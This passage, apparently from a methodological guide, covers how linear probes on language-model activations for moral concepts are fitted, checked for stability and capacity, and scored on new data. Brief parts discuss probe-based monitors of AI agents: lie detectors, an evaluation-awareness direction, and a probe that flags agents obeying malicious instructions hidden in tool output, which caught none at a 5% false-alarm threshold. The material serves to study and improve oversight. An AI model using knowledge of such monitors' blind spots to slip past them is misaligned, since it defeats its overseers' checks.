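Suppose that in the target texts x₂ varies with formality and no longer moves with x₁. The wrong texts are at (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the acceptable ones are at (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The difference of means now has an AUROC of 1. LDA gives the wrong texts scores of −7 and 17 and the acceptable ones −17 and 7, so its AUROC falls to 0.75 because its correction relied on a relationship that held only in the source texts. Marks and Tegmark accordingly used the covariance correction for held-out data from the same dataset and dropped it for new datasets.

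Logistic regression has the same weakness as LDA here. When a hyperplane (a flat boundary) separates the classes perfectly and the weights aren't penalized, the weights keep growing and their direction approaches the one with the widest gap between the classes. In the toy source data, that direction is (3, −2), which, like LDA's, subtracts x₂ and scores 0.75 on the target.

No single method of fitting the probe did best in every experiment. Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means transferred about as well as logistic regression in Llama 2 13B and 70B, but worse in the 7B model. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression did best on the shifted high-stakes data and the difference of means did best on the shifted sycophancy data.

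### Regularisation

A covariance matrix for 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With fewer texts than numbers it has no inverse, so LDA needs an adjustment. Sadeghi and Becker use

w = (C + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the toy example, this direction is proportional to (2.5 + λ, −2). With λ = 0 it is the LDA direction, with λ = 7.5 it is (10, −2), and as λ grows it approaches the difference of means. With equal numbers of positive and negative texts, a growing penalty moves logistic regression the same way.

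A larger λ may therefore lower the source score while making the probe less dependent on correlations specific to the source. The best value depends on how far those correlations carry over to the target, and the researcher has to choose both λ and the layer without target labels. A λ copied from another study can be far too large or too small because the scale of activations differs between models. The average within-class variance of a number in the activations is about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma 3 12B, so Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of that variance. The training procedure can also affect transfer. Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes could transfer much worse than small neural networks, depending on how the probes were trained.

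### When an accurate probe has an uncertain direction

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* trained each of its moral-foundation probes on 64 sentences, using activations of 2,048 numbers. With far fewer examples than dimensions, a probe can typically fit even random labels, and many different hyperplanes fit the real labels.

Suppose w separates the 64 sentences, and let u be any vector orthogonal to all 64 activations. Then u·x is zero for every training sentence, so w + u gives each one the same score as w. There are at least 2,048 − 64 = 1,984 linearly independent choices of u. On a new text, u·x may be large, and the two probes can then disagree completely. High accuracy on held-out source sentences constrains the probe only in directions along which those sentences vary.

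A bootstrap check measures how much the direction depends on the particular examples:

1. Draw 32 of the 32 training pairs at random with replacement, keeping each pair together. A draw contains about 20 different pairs, some of them repeated.
2. Retrain the probe on the draw.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the new direction and the one from the full training set.
4. Repeat 200 times and average the similarities.

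*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* counts a direction as stable if the average exceeds 0.8. In the 16-layer model OLMo-2 1B, averages in the first six layers were mostly between 0.74 and 0.80, while those in later layers exceeded the threshold with one narrow exception. This difference was hard to detect from accuracy, since each of the six probes scored at least 87.5% at every layer.

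The 0.8 limit is a convention, and a direction that meets it exactly still differs from the original by 37 degrees. The check is somewhat lenient because every draw reuses sentences from the full training set. Training two probes on separate halves of the data would be stricter, though each would have fewer examples. A direction can also be stable because of a confound. If every wrong act in the source data is violent, the same will be true in every draw, so the check can't show whether the probe detects wrongness or violence. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of chemical models, found bootstrap similarities close to 1 for most properties but warns that this doesn't rule out confounds.

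Ordinary cosine can also mislead when some numbers vary far more than others. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses a version weighted by the covariance matrix S of all the activations:

w₁ᵀSw₂ / √(w₁ᵀSw₁ · w₂ᵀSw₂)

This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores. In the toy example, the difference-of-means and LDA probes have an ordinary cosine of 0.78. Their scores correlate at 0.68 on the source but only 0.38 on the target. Researchers can compute this correlation on target texts without labels to check early whether equally plausible probes disagree there.

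### What to report

To rebuild a probe, another researcher needs:

- the exact model version and numerical precision (for example, 8-bit);
- the texts, their labels and the split, including whether pairs stayed together;
- any instruction, chat format or other text around each example;
- the layer, whether numbering starts at 0 or 1, and the data used to choose it;
- the tokens included and the method of combining them;
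- the means and standard deviations used for scaling, and the data they came from;
- the fitting method, the penalty and its units, and how the researcher chose it;
- for iterative training, the optimiser, learning rate, number of steps and random seed;
- the final w and b, with the bootstrap similarity of w.

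## Scoring performance on new data

A probe's accuracy can fall on new data because its direction no longer separates the classes well, or only because its threshold is in the wrong place. Telling which requires measures other than accuracy.

Suppose a probe for wrongness gives acceptable texts an average score of −1 and wrong texts an average of +1, and the scores in each class follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0 then classifies 84% of texts correctly. The AUROC is the probability that a random wrong text scores higher than a random acceptable one. The difference between their scores averages 2 and has a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026)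 gives the general formula, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations.

Suppose every score is 1.5 higher on the new texts. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But the acceptable texts now average 0.5, so 69% of them score above the threshold of 0, and accuracy falls to 65%. Moving the threshold to 1.5 brings accuracy back to 84%.

| Data | Class averages | AUROC | Accuracy at 0 | Acceptable texts flagged | Accuracy at the best threshold |
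|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 and 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 16% | 0.84 |
| Every score rises by 1.5 | 0.5 and 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 69% | 0.84 |
| Classes move closer | −0.39 and 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 35% | 0.65 |

When the classes move closer together, accuracy at a threshold of 0 is also 0.65, but no other threshold does better because the probe's direction no longer separates the classes well.

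A uniform rise in scores is natural for a linear probe. If a new register adds the same vector δ to every activation, each score changes from w·x + b to w·x + b + w·δ, and w·δ is the same for every text.

### From plain sentences to dilemmas

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, by Reblitz-Richardson, tests both parts of transfer on moral concepts. It trains six probes, each on 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, all plain declarative statements. It then tests them on another 8 pairs per moral foundation. The main model is OLMo-2 1B, with the larger OLMo-2 7B as a check.

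The new data were 300 dilemmas in a narrative style, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations. In a conflict between care and authority, for example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote these texts too, and each is again paired with a neutral text.

Reblitz-Richardson scored the directions by pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the moral text scores higher than its neutral partner, which needs no threshold. The trained probes exceeded 95% on the dilemmas for every foundation. Difference-of-means directions also averaged over 90%, with authority lowest at about 91%. The gap between the declarative test pairs and the dilemmas averaged under four percentage points, but there were only eight test pairs per foundation, so each one changes a foundation's accuracy by 12.5 points.

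With their original thresholds, some of the probes did far worse. Reblitz-Richardson measured this by Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing. In the invented example, the rise of 1.5 lowers J from 0.68 to 0.30. The care and fairness probes transferred well, but the authority and loyalty probes each had a J below 0.2. Reblitz-Richardson reports lower transfer for the larger model, 54.0% for the 7B model compared with 61.3% for the 1B model.

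Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the directions carry over but the thresholds don't, with the largest threshold shifts for authority and loyalty. That may well be right, but pair accuracy can't establish it. Pair accuracy compares each dilemma only with its own neutral partner, so anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out. For example, if three pairs have scores of 3.1 and 3.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and −0.9 and −1.0, with the moral text first, pair accuracy is 100%. But the AUROC is only 6/9, or 0.67, and no single threshold classifies more than four of the six texts correctly. The authority probe's poor J could therefore come from a uniform shift, which a new threshold would fix, or from shifts that differ between dilemmas, which it wouldn't. An AUROC over all the dilemmas and neutral sentences would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

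It is also unclear which concept transferred, because every dilemma is compared with a neutral sentence. A probe can score well by detecting moral topics in general, as it could on the training pairs. Comparing dilemmas that involve authority with dilemmas that don't would test for authority in particular.

### Directions from two datasets

A second result in the same paper looks much less encouraging. Reblitz-Richardson built new directions from 30 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes, using the five clearest for each foundation. The vignettes are short scenarios that psychologists published in 2015 with the share of respondents who assigned each one to its intended foundation. Reblitz-Richardson computed the directions for both datasets as differences of means in OLMo-2 7B, then compared the two directions for each foundation at layer 12. The cosine similarities were 0.21 for liberty, 0.20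 for sanctity, 0.19 for care, 0.17 for loyalty, 0.14 for fairness and 0.07 for authority, so even the closest pair was 78 degrees apart.

A probe built from one dataset could still work on the other despite such low cosines. Suppose two numbers in the activation both rise with wrongness, and the probe from one dataset uses only the first number while the probe from the other uses only the second. The cosine between the probes is 0, yet each may rank the other dataset's texts well. The covariance-weighted cosine, also called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, would be a better guide to whether the two probes' scores agree.

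Five vignettes also give a very noisy estimate. If two estimates each have a cosine of 0.4 with the same true direction, and their errors are independent, their cosine with each other will be only about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The low values could therefore be due to small samples, real differences between the datasets, or both.

Reblitz-Richardson reads the positive cosines as evidence that the directions belong to the model and aren't artefacts of one dataset. They are larger than expected for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, where cosines mostly fall within 0.03 of zero. But the vignette directions for *different* foundations had an average cosine of at least 0.42 with each other at every layer. The care direction from the vignettes is therefore much more similar to the typical direction from the other vignettes than to the care direction from the original sentences. Comparing care in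 one dataset with, say, fairness in the other would provide a useful baseline. If that cosine were also near 0.2, the agreement between datasets would reflect moral or emotional text in general rather than care specifically.

The dilemmas are evidence that the ranking of moral versus neutral texts holds when the style changes, at least when one language model wrote both sets of texts. The vignettes give little reason to think that anyone has yet found a direction for authority that would also appear in a different dataset. Using the original probes to score the vignettes against matched neutral texts would connect the two results.

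### How far thresholds move

In other fields too, a probe's direction can transfer better than its threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests difference-of-means probes that detect breaches of written rules in 20 regulatory domains. The average AUROC was 0.952 within a domain and 0.943 across domains, and it never fell below 0.79 for any of the 380 source-target pairs. A threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain gave a median false-alarm rate of 7% in other domains, but 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. Average accuracy obscured this problem because it fell only from 0.903 to 0.880, although accuracy was 0.556 in the worst cases. The probes probably detected a general sign of wrongdoing, since deleting or swapping the rule barely affected detection.

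*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that the best threshold for classifiers of malicious prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. Using 0.5 for every dataset lowered F1 (a score that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct) by 17 points on one dataset and by less than one point on two others.

Medicine has a longer record of testing predictive models on new data. EuroSCORE, for example, predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. The model ranked patients by risk about equally well throughout, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85. But its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A hospital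 that reserved extra care for patients above a fixed predicted risk would have given it to more and more patients unnecessarily.

A probe's direction can also fail on new data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that moving medical question-answering probes from a textbook register to three others lowered their AUROC by 0.095 on average. Changing the threshold can't recover that loss, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

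If only the threshold has failed, a few labelled target examples may be enough to repair it. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests this for probes that predict whether a video model has seen enough to answer a question, keeping the direction fixed and refitting the threshold on eight labelled videos. But eight examples can't guarantee a low false-alarm rate. If a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent negative examples, the chance that the true false-alarm rate still exceeds α is (1 − α)^m. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that bringing this chance down to 5% for α = 0.05 requires m to be at least log 0.05 / log 0.95, which rounds up to 59. For α = 0.01, m must be at least 299.

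### What the common measures can hide

A full train-by-test matrix shows how each source transfers to each target. The AUROCs below are invented.

| Trained on | Tested on crowd-written scenarios | Tested on forum posts | Tested on court judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-written scenarios | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Forum posts | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Court judgments | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The diagonal holds the in-distribution scores. Transfer needn't be symmetric. A probe trained on forum posts scores 0.93 on crowd-written scenarios, while one trained on crowd-written scenarios scores 0.84 on forum posts. The six transfer scores average 0.74, which is a poor guide to any one of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a full matrix for Llama 3.3 70B, in which every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. But the probe trained on "expectation-inverted" lying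 scored about 0.28 on five other types of truth, so it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. An average over many targets could easily hide such low scores.

**Drop from the in-distribution score.** The probe trained on crowd-written scenarios drops by 0.37 on court judgments. Only part of that drop is due to poor transfer, because even a probe trained on court judgments scores only 0.74 on them. The judgments may have noisier labels, or the model may represent wrongness less clearly in legal prose. The drop can also grow because the in-distribution score rises. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie in their training data and 0.67 on new types. Beyond about 560 training examples, more data kept raising the in-distribution score while scores on new types fell.

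**Share of the gap closed.** This compares an improved probe with both the original one and the target-trained one:

share = (improved − original) / (target-trained − original)

Raising the score on court judgments from 0.61 to 0.67 closes 0.06/0.13, or 46%, of the gap. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the same ratio for strong models trained on a weaker model's labels, calling it "performance gap recovered". The share becomes unstable when the gap is small. The gap from forum posts to crowd-written scenarios is only 0.05, so a random error of 0.02 changes the share by 40 percentage points. For this reason, Yoo and Skapars (2026), who report this share in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, call one target with little room for improvement uninformative. The ceiling may also be too low if the target-trained probe had few training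 examples, which makes every other probe look closer to the ceiling than it is.

**Worst target.** A developer who doesn't know where a probe will be used has good reason to look at its lowest score. But the lowest score falls as the number of targets grows, even if all of them are equally hard. If every true AUROC is 0.80 and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.04, the worst of five targets will score about 0.75 on average, and the worst of twenty about 0.73. Researchers should report the worst target's sample size and the interval around its score.

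**AUROC** depends on which negatives the test includes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes for harmful requests had AUROCs of roughly 0.71 to 0.87 against harmless prompts that look harmful, and at least 0.94 against ordinary instructions. AUROC also averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. Gao tested a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC over individual runs was 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe run.

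**Accuracy at the source threshold** comes closest of these measures to showing how a probe would perform if someone deployed it unchanged, but it depends heavily on how common the concept is.

### Rare cases

Most benchmarks contain about as many positive examples as negative ones, but serious wrongdoing in an agent's work logs should be rare. Suppose one case in 1,000 is wrongful, and a probe flags 90% of wrongful cases and 5% of the others. Among 100,000 cases, it would flag 90 of the 100 wrongful ones and 4,995 of the other 99,900, so only 1.8% of its flags would be correct. On a balanced benchmark, about 95% would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct when one case in 1,000 is wrongful, the share of non-wrongful cases flagged would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

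AUROC, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the base rate, as long as the kinds of positives and negatives stay the same. Accuracy does, and it is almost useless when positives are rare. If 1 in 1,000 examples is positive, a probe that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. In some target sets in *Have I Seen Enough?*, the video model was ready to answer in only 13% to 29% of cases. The probe's AUROC on these sets was 0.65 to 0.76, but even with the best possible threshold, its accuracy was less than three percentage points higher than that of always answering "not ready".

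The more often a monitor checks a task, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If it checks an innocent task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With twenty checks, it is 64%. Gao therefore argues for setting the threshold per task. This isn't always enough. In the test with hidden instructions, thresholds meant to give false alarms on 10% of cases gave them on 18.7% to 20% of the test cases.

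### The number of target datasets

A test with 10,000 forum posts can measure a probe's AUROC on that forum very precisely, but it gives much less information about how the probe will perform on other forums. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) discusses an older case of overgeneralizing from one sample, which Herbert Clark described in psychology in 1973. Researchers would test people on a sample of nouns and verbs, treat those words as if they were the whole language, and report differences that a new sample of words wouldn't reproduce.

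For an average over k independently chosen target datasets,

variance of the average = (τ² + v) / k

where τ² is the variance of the true scores between datasets and v is the average error variance from having finitely many items in each. Collecting more items shrinks v but leaves τ² alone. Items can also be less numerous than they look. As *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, if the results for several questions about one passage are perfectly correlated, they count as a single observation. Ten comments from the same argument may not be worth much more than one.

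Suppose a probe has AUROCs of 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74 and 0.65 on five targets, each measured almost without error. The average is 0.80 and the standard deviation s is 0.11. A 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 0.67 to 0.93. Someone who wants to use the probe on a sixth dataset needs a prediction interval instead:

average ± t·s·√(1 + 1/k)

With t = 2.78 for five datasets, the prediction interval runs from 0.47 to the maximum of 1, so the probe could score anywhere from chance to a perfect ranking on the next dataset. With twenty datasets and the same spread, the interval for the average narrows to between 0.75 and 0.85, but the prediction interval still starts at 0.57. Testing on more datasets mainly shows how much transfer varies, without reducing that variation. Both intervals assume that scores are roughly normal and that the datasets resemble a random sample of the ones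 that matter, but benchmark datasets rarely do.

Real results can vary almost as widely. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of COVID-19 deaths tested on 24 groups of patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval from 0.63 to 0.87. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares text classifiers on ten datasets. The three best systems without task-specific training averaged only about one point of F1 below a classifier trained on the target data, but on single datasets either approach won by up to 22 points. A study using only one dataset could therefore have found a large advantage for either approach, depending on the dataset.

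The definition of a separate dataset matters as much as the number of datasets. The 20 regulatory domains in Sadhu and colleagues' study all come from one benchmark. When the researchers left out that benchmark and trained on ten others, the AUROC on it was 0.783, compared with 0.943 for transfer between its own domains. When they withheld every compliance dataset, or every safety dataset, transfer to the missing family fell to about chance. By this standard, Reblitz-Richardson's 300 dilemmas are one target dataset, and it is fairly similar to the training data because the same language model wrote both.

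## Checking whether the probe learned the task by itself

A probe's score depends both on the activations and on how much the probe can learn without them. Suppose a researcher numbers the training sentences and replaces each activation with a vector that has a 1 at the position matching the sentence's number and 0 everywhere else. These vectors carry no information about right and wrong, but a linear probe can still fit the training labels perfectly by giving a positive weight to each sentence labeled wrong and a negative weight to each one labeled acceptable.

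This probe would fail a held-out test, because new sentences have new numbers. But held-out texts often share something with the training texts, such as a scenario or a verb. A probe that has memorised the label "wrong" for sentences about the dentist will correctly classify a new sentence about the dentist if that one is also labelled "wrong". The greater a probe's capacity (roughly, the range of labellings it can fit), the less we can infer from a good score about how the model represents the concept.

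### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Linear probes have a reputation for low capacity, but they have plenty when an activation contains more numbers than there are training texts. There are 2ᵖ ways to sort p points into two classes. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of them a linear classifier can reproduce. If the classifier has N adjustable numbers (its weights, plus b), the count is

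C(p, N) = 2 · Σ (p − 1 choose i), summed over i from 0 to N − 1.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane can separate a labelling of the existing points, the labelling stays separable when the new point is added to at least one of the two classes. Either class works if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point leaves one fewer adjustable number, so this happens for C(p, N − 1) labellings. Therefore C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), which leads to the formula.

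For four points in a plane, N is 3, and a line can separate 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it can't separate are those that pair diagonally opposite corners.

The moral-foundation probes in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* each have 2,048 weights plus b, so N is 2,049, and each has 64 training sentences. The sum therefore includes every term up to i = 63 and equals 2⁶³, so the count is 2⁶⁴, which is every possible labelling. This requires the points to be in general position, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others once each has an extra 1 to go with b. The activations of 64 different sentences would normally meet this condition. Each probe could therefore fit any labels perfectly, including ones chosen by coin flip, so a perfect training score is no evidence about morality.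 With 4,098 texts, a probe of this size could fit half of all labellings perfectly, and with 4,500 only about one in a billion.

Cover also calculated the chance that classifiers that fit the training data perfectly can disagree about a new point. For random labels, it is C(p, N − 1) / C(p, N), which equals 1 for 64 texts and 2,049 adjustable numbers. When N is large and β = p/N, the number of texts per adjustable number, is above 2, the chance is about 1/(β − 1), so lowering it to 10% would take about 22,500 texts. Cover's calculation leaves out two things that can help a probe trained on 64 sentences do well on held-out ones: activations from the same class tend to cluster, and fitting methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes.

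### Control tasks and selectivity

The usual check on capacity comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 grammatical tags, and built a matching task that a probe can solve only by memorising:

1. List the distinct words in the dataset.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, with about the same frequencies as the real tags.
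3. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, in both the training and the test data.
4. Train a probe of the same kind, with the same settings, on these tags.
5. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags follow no rule, so a probe has to learn them word by word. Each word has the same tag in training and test, so memorising the tags in training also helps on the test. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus correct guesses on the rest.

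Hewitt and Liang used activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model that is now a historical one.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network could have reached most of that accuracy by memorising words. The table doesn't prove that it did, since selectivity measures what a probe can memorise, not what it memorised on the real task. Shrinking the hidden layer barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting by switching off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

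Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 and 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe may have used a word's identity as a shortcut to its grammatical tag.

One objection is that the activations help with the random task too, because a probe can memorise words only if the activations identify them. For example, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that learns a prompt instead of training a separate classifier, and it reached 74.48% on random tags. It had the worst selectivity of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A control score therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

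Researchers still regularly use control tasks. Wang and colleagues define how decodable a concept is by its selectivity, and track it across 19 stages of a model's training. For tasks on pairs or triples of words, they give each pair or triple its own random label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original method to grammatical tags. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) subtracts a linear probe's selectivity from that of a small neural network, and treats a negative result as a sign that the network's extra capacity went into fitting spurious patterns.

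### Description length

A probe that has to memorise usually needs more examples than one that can pick up a regularity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this into a measurement. Imagine that two people both have the activations but only one has the labels, which she wants to send to the other in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both people then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the other person has all n labels. The total, called the online code length, is

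L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their activations), summed over i from 1 to S − 1.

K is the number of classes, t₁ to t_S are the points where the blocks end (t_S = n), and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first tᵢ examples gives to the correct labels in the next block. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 50% takes one bit to encode, and one to which it gives 95% takes 0.07 bits.

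The following invented example has 64 texts with two possible labels. For simplicity, the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability.

| Labels sent | Training examples so far | Real labels: probability | Real labels: bits | Control labels: probability | Control labels: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0 | 0.50 | 8.0 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.80 | 2.6 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
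| 17–32 | 16 | 0.90 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 11.8 |
| 33–64 | 32 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 10.3 |
| Total | | | 15.4 | | 38.1 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 64 bits. The two probes might be equally accurate on a test set after training on all 64 texts, but the control labels take more than twice as many bits to send as the real labels because the probe learned them slowly.

Voita and Titov found a more extreme case in ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context. Accuracy was higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173. When they repeated the comparison with ten sizes of probe, accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags every time.

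A value probe trained on a few dozen texts with no penalty on its weights can become extremely confident, and a single label to which it gave a probability of 0.001 adds about ten bits to the code length. The code length then depends on the probe's overconfidence as much as on the concept. Rewordings of one scenario should also go in the same block, because otherwise the probe can shorten the code by recognising the scenario.

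### Untrained models and random directions

Another way to find out what the probe contributes is to train it on activations from a network of the same design with random weights, run on the same texts. Probes trained this way can score surprisingly high, as in several studies Belinkov cites, because a random network still turns different words into different vectors, and the probe can learn which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on a network with untrained upper layers, almost the same as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was much lower, at 20.6 compared with 31.4.

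For moral probes, the first checkpoint of a model with a published training history provides this baseline. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on the pairs that swap a loaded verb for a neutral one at 37 stages of OLMo-2 1B's early training. Averaged over layers, accuracy was 58.6% before any training, 73.1% after 1,000 steps and 94.2% after 4,000. The probe couldn't have reached 94% without something the model had learned. But the model may have learned little more than which verbs are loaded, because a classifier given only individual words reached 86% on the same dataset.

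*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a weaker control. It compares random directions with a direction meant to separate tests from real use. The random directions had AUROCs of about 0.5 at every layer of six models, which rules out the possibility that almost any direction would have separated the two sets of test prompts. But random directions aren't trained, so the comparison does not measure a probe's capacity to learn the task by itself. A direction that tracked the prompts' formatting would also outperform random directions.

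### What is left for a probe to measure

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the question that control tasks are meant to answer. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about a label T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known. A model computes R from the text S by a fixed procedure, so, as with the layers of an image network, I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). Two different texts will also almost never produce exactly the same activations, so it is possible in principle to work back from R to S. The two quantities are therefore equal. The activations hold exactly as much information about wrongness as the sentence does, and the same argument applies to most untrained networks.

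On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the label or the probe learned the task. The best probe is the most accurate one, whatever its size, because it gives the closest estimate of the information. If the probe were a second language model, it could reconstruct the sentence from the activations and make its own judgment of the act, so it would score well even if the first model had no representation of morality.

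Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that probing could instead be seen as measuring how *easily* one can extract the information, but they point out that nobody had defined ease properly. Ease of extraction still seems the right way to interpret results from value probes. If a simple probe finds a distinction after a few examples, the model already largely separates the cases, and its later layers could use the distinction too. A complex probe may have learned the distinction from a few thousand labelled examples, and then there is less reason to expect it to work on other kinds of data.

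They also criticise control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. This objection is weaker for a probe meant for new kinds of text, where the memorised scenarios won't come up again. They propose replacing control tasks with control functions, which remove something from the activations, such as a word's context, and measure how much information is lost. Belinkov's survey reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found the two kinds of control almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

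In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes of different complexity on the same activations, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep each probe unless another is both simpler and more accurate. They use both measures because accuracy alone brings back the problem of the second language model, while simplicity alone makes a vector that only identifies the word appear to encode more grammar than BERT's activations do. Even the full curves sometimes favoured plain word vectors over BERT on simple tagging tasks. BERT had a clear advantage only when the task was to parse whole sentences, so an easy task can fail to show what a model has learned.

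Their measures of complexity need adapting for a yes-or-no value probe. One is the rank of the weight matrix, but a linear probe with a single weight vector always has rank 1. Another is the accuracy a probe can reach on training data with shuffled labels, but by Cover's result this is 100% for an unpenalised probe with 64 texts. The length of the weight vector w still works if the activations are standardised, and so does the number of principal components the probe may use. If the held-out score levels off while w is still short or the probe uses only a few components, the distinction is easy to extract.

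### Control tasks for value labels

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) used a control task for the genre of a passage, and the real probes did better than the controls. But if every text gets its own random label, memorising the training labels can't help the probe on held-out texts. Control accuracy on those texts will therefore be about 50% whatever the probe's capacity, and selectivity will be the ordinary accuracy minus 50 points.

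The random label therefore has to be assigned to something that recurs. In a value dataset, that could be the scenario, the template or the key verb. The control then tests different things depending on whether the same scenarios, templates or verbs appear in both the training and test sets.

| One random label for each | Groups shared between training and test | Whole groups held out |
|---|---|---|
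| Scenario, in all its rewordings | Control score: can the probe recognise a story it has seen? | Real score: does the probe work on new stories? |
| Template, such as "Is it OK to …?" | Control score: can it recognise the sentence frame? | Real score: does it work in a new frame? |
| Key verb | Control score: can it recognise the verb? | Real score: does it work on verbs it never saw in training? |

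When whole groups are held out, the control score should be close to 50%, since the test groups' labels are unrelated to the training labels. A clearly higher score suggests a leak, such as near-duplicate scenarios counted as separate. Reblitz-Richardson describes the version that holds out verbs and other key words as a standard check but did not run it, relying instead on pairs built in a way not used in training.

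Recognising a group helps a probe on the real task only if the group predicts the real label. In a set of minimal pairs, each scenario has one wrong and one acceptable version, so recognising the scenario does not help. A probe may still score 95% on the scenario control, which leaves it with almost no selectivity. The control for such a dataset should instead randomise labels by contrast word, such as "humiliate" or "protect".

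Another control shuffles the labels within each group of sentences, so the group still predicts the label but nothing else in the sentence does. For example, a dataset might have 100 sentences about lying, 80 of them labeled wrong, and 100 about giving, 20 of them labeled wrong. The researcher shuffles the labels among the sentences about lying, and separately among those about giving. A probe that reads only the verb has an AUROC of 0.80 on the shuffled labels. If the real probe has an AUROC of 0.93, it gets 0.13 from something other than the verb, which is much less than its margin of 0.43 over guessing.

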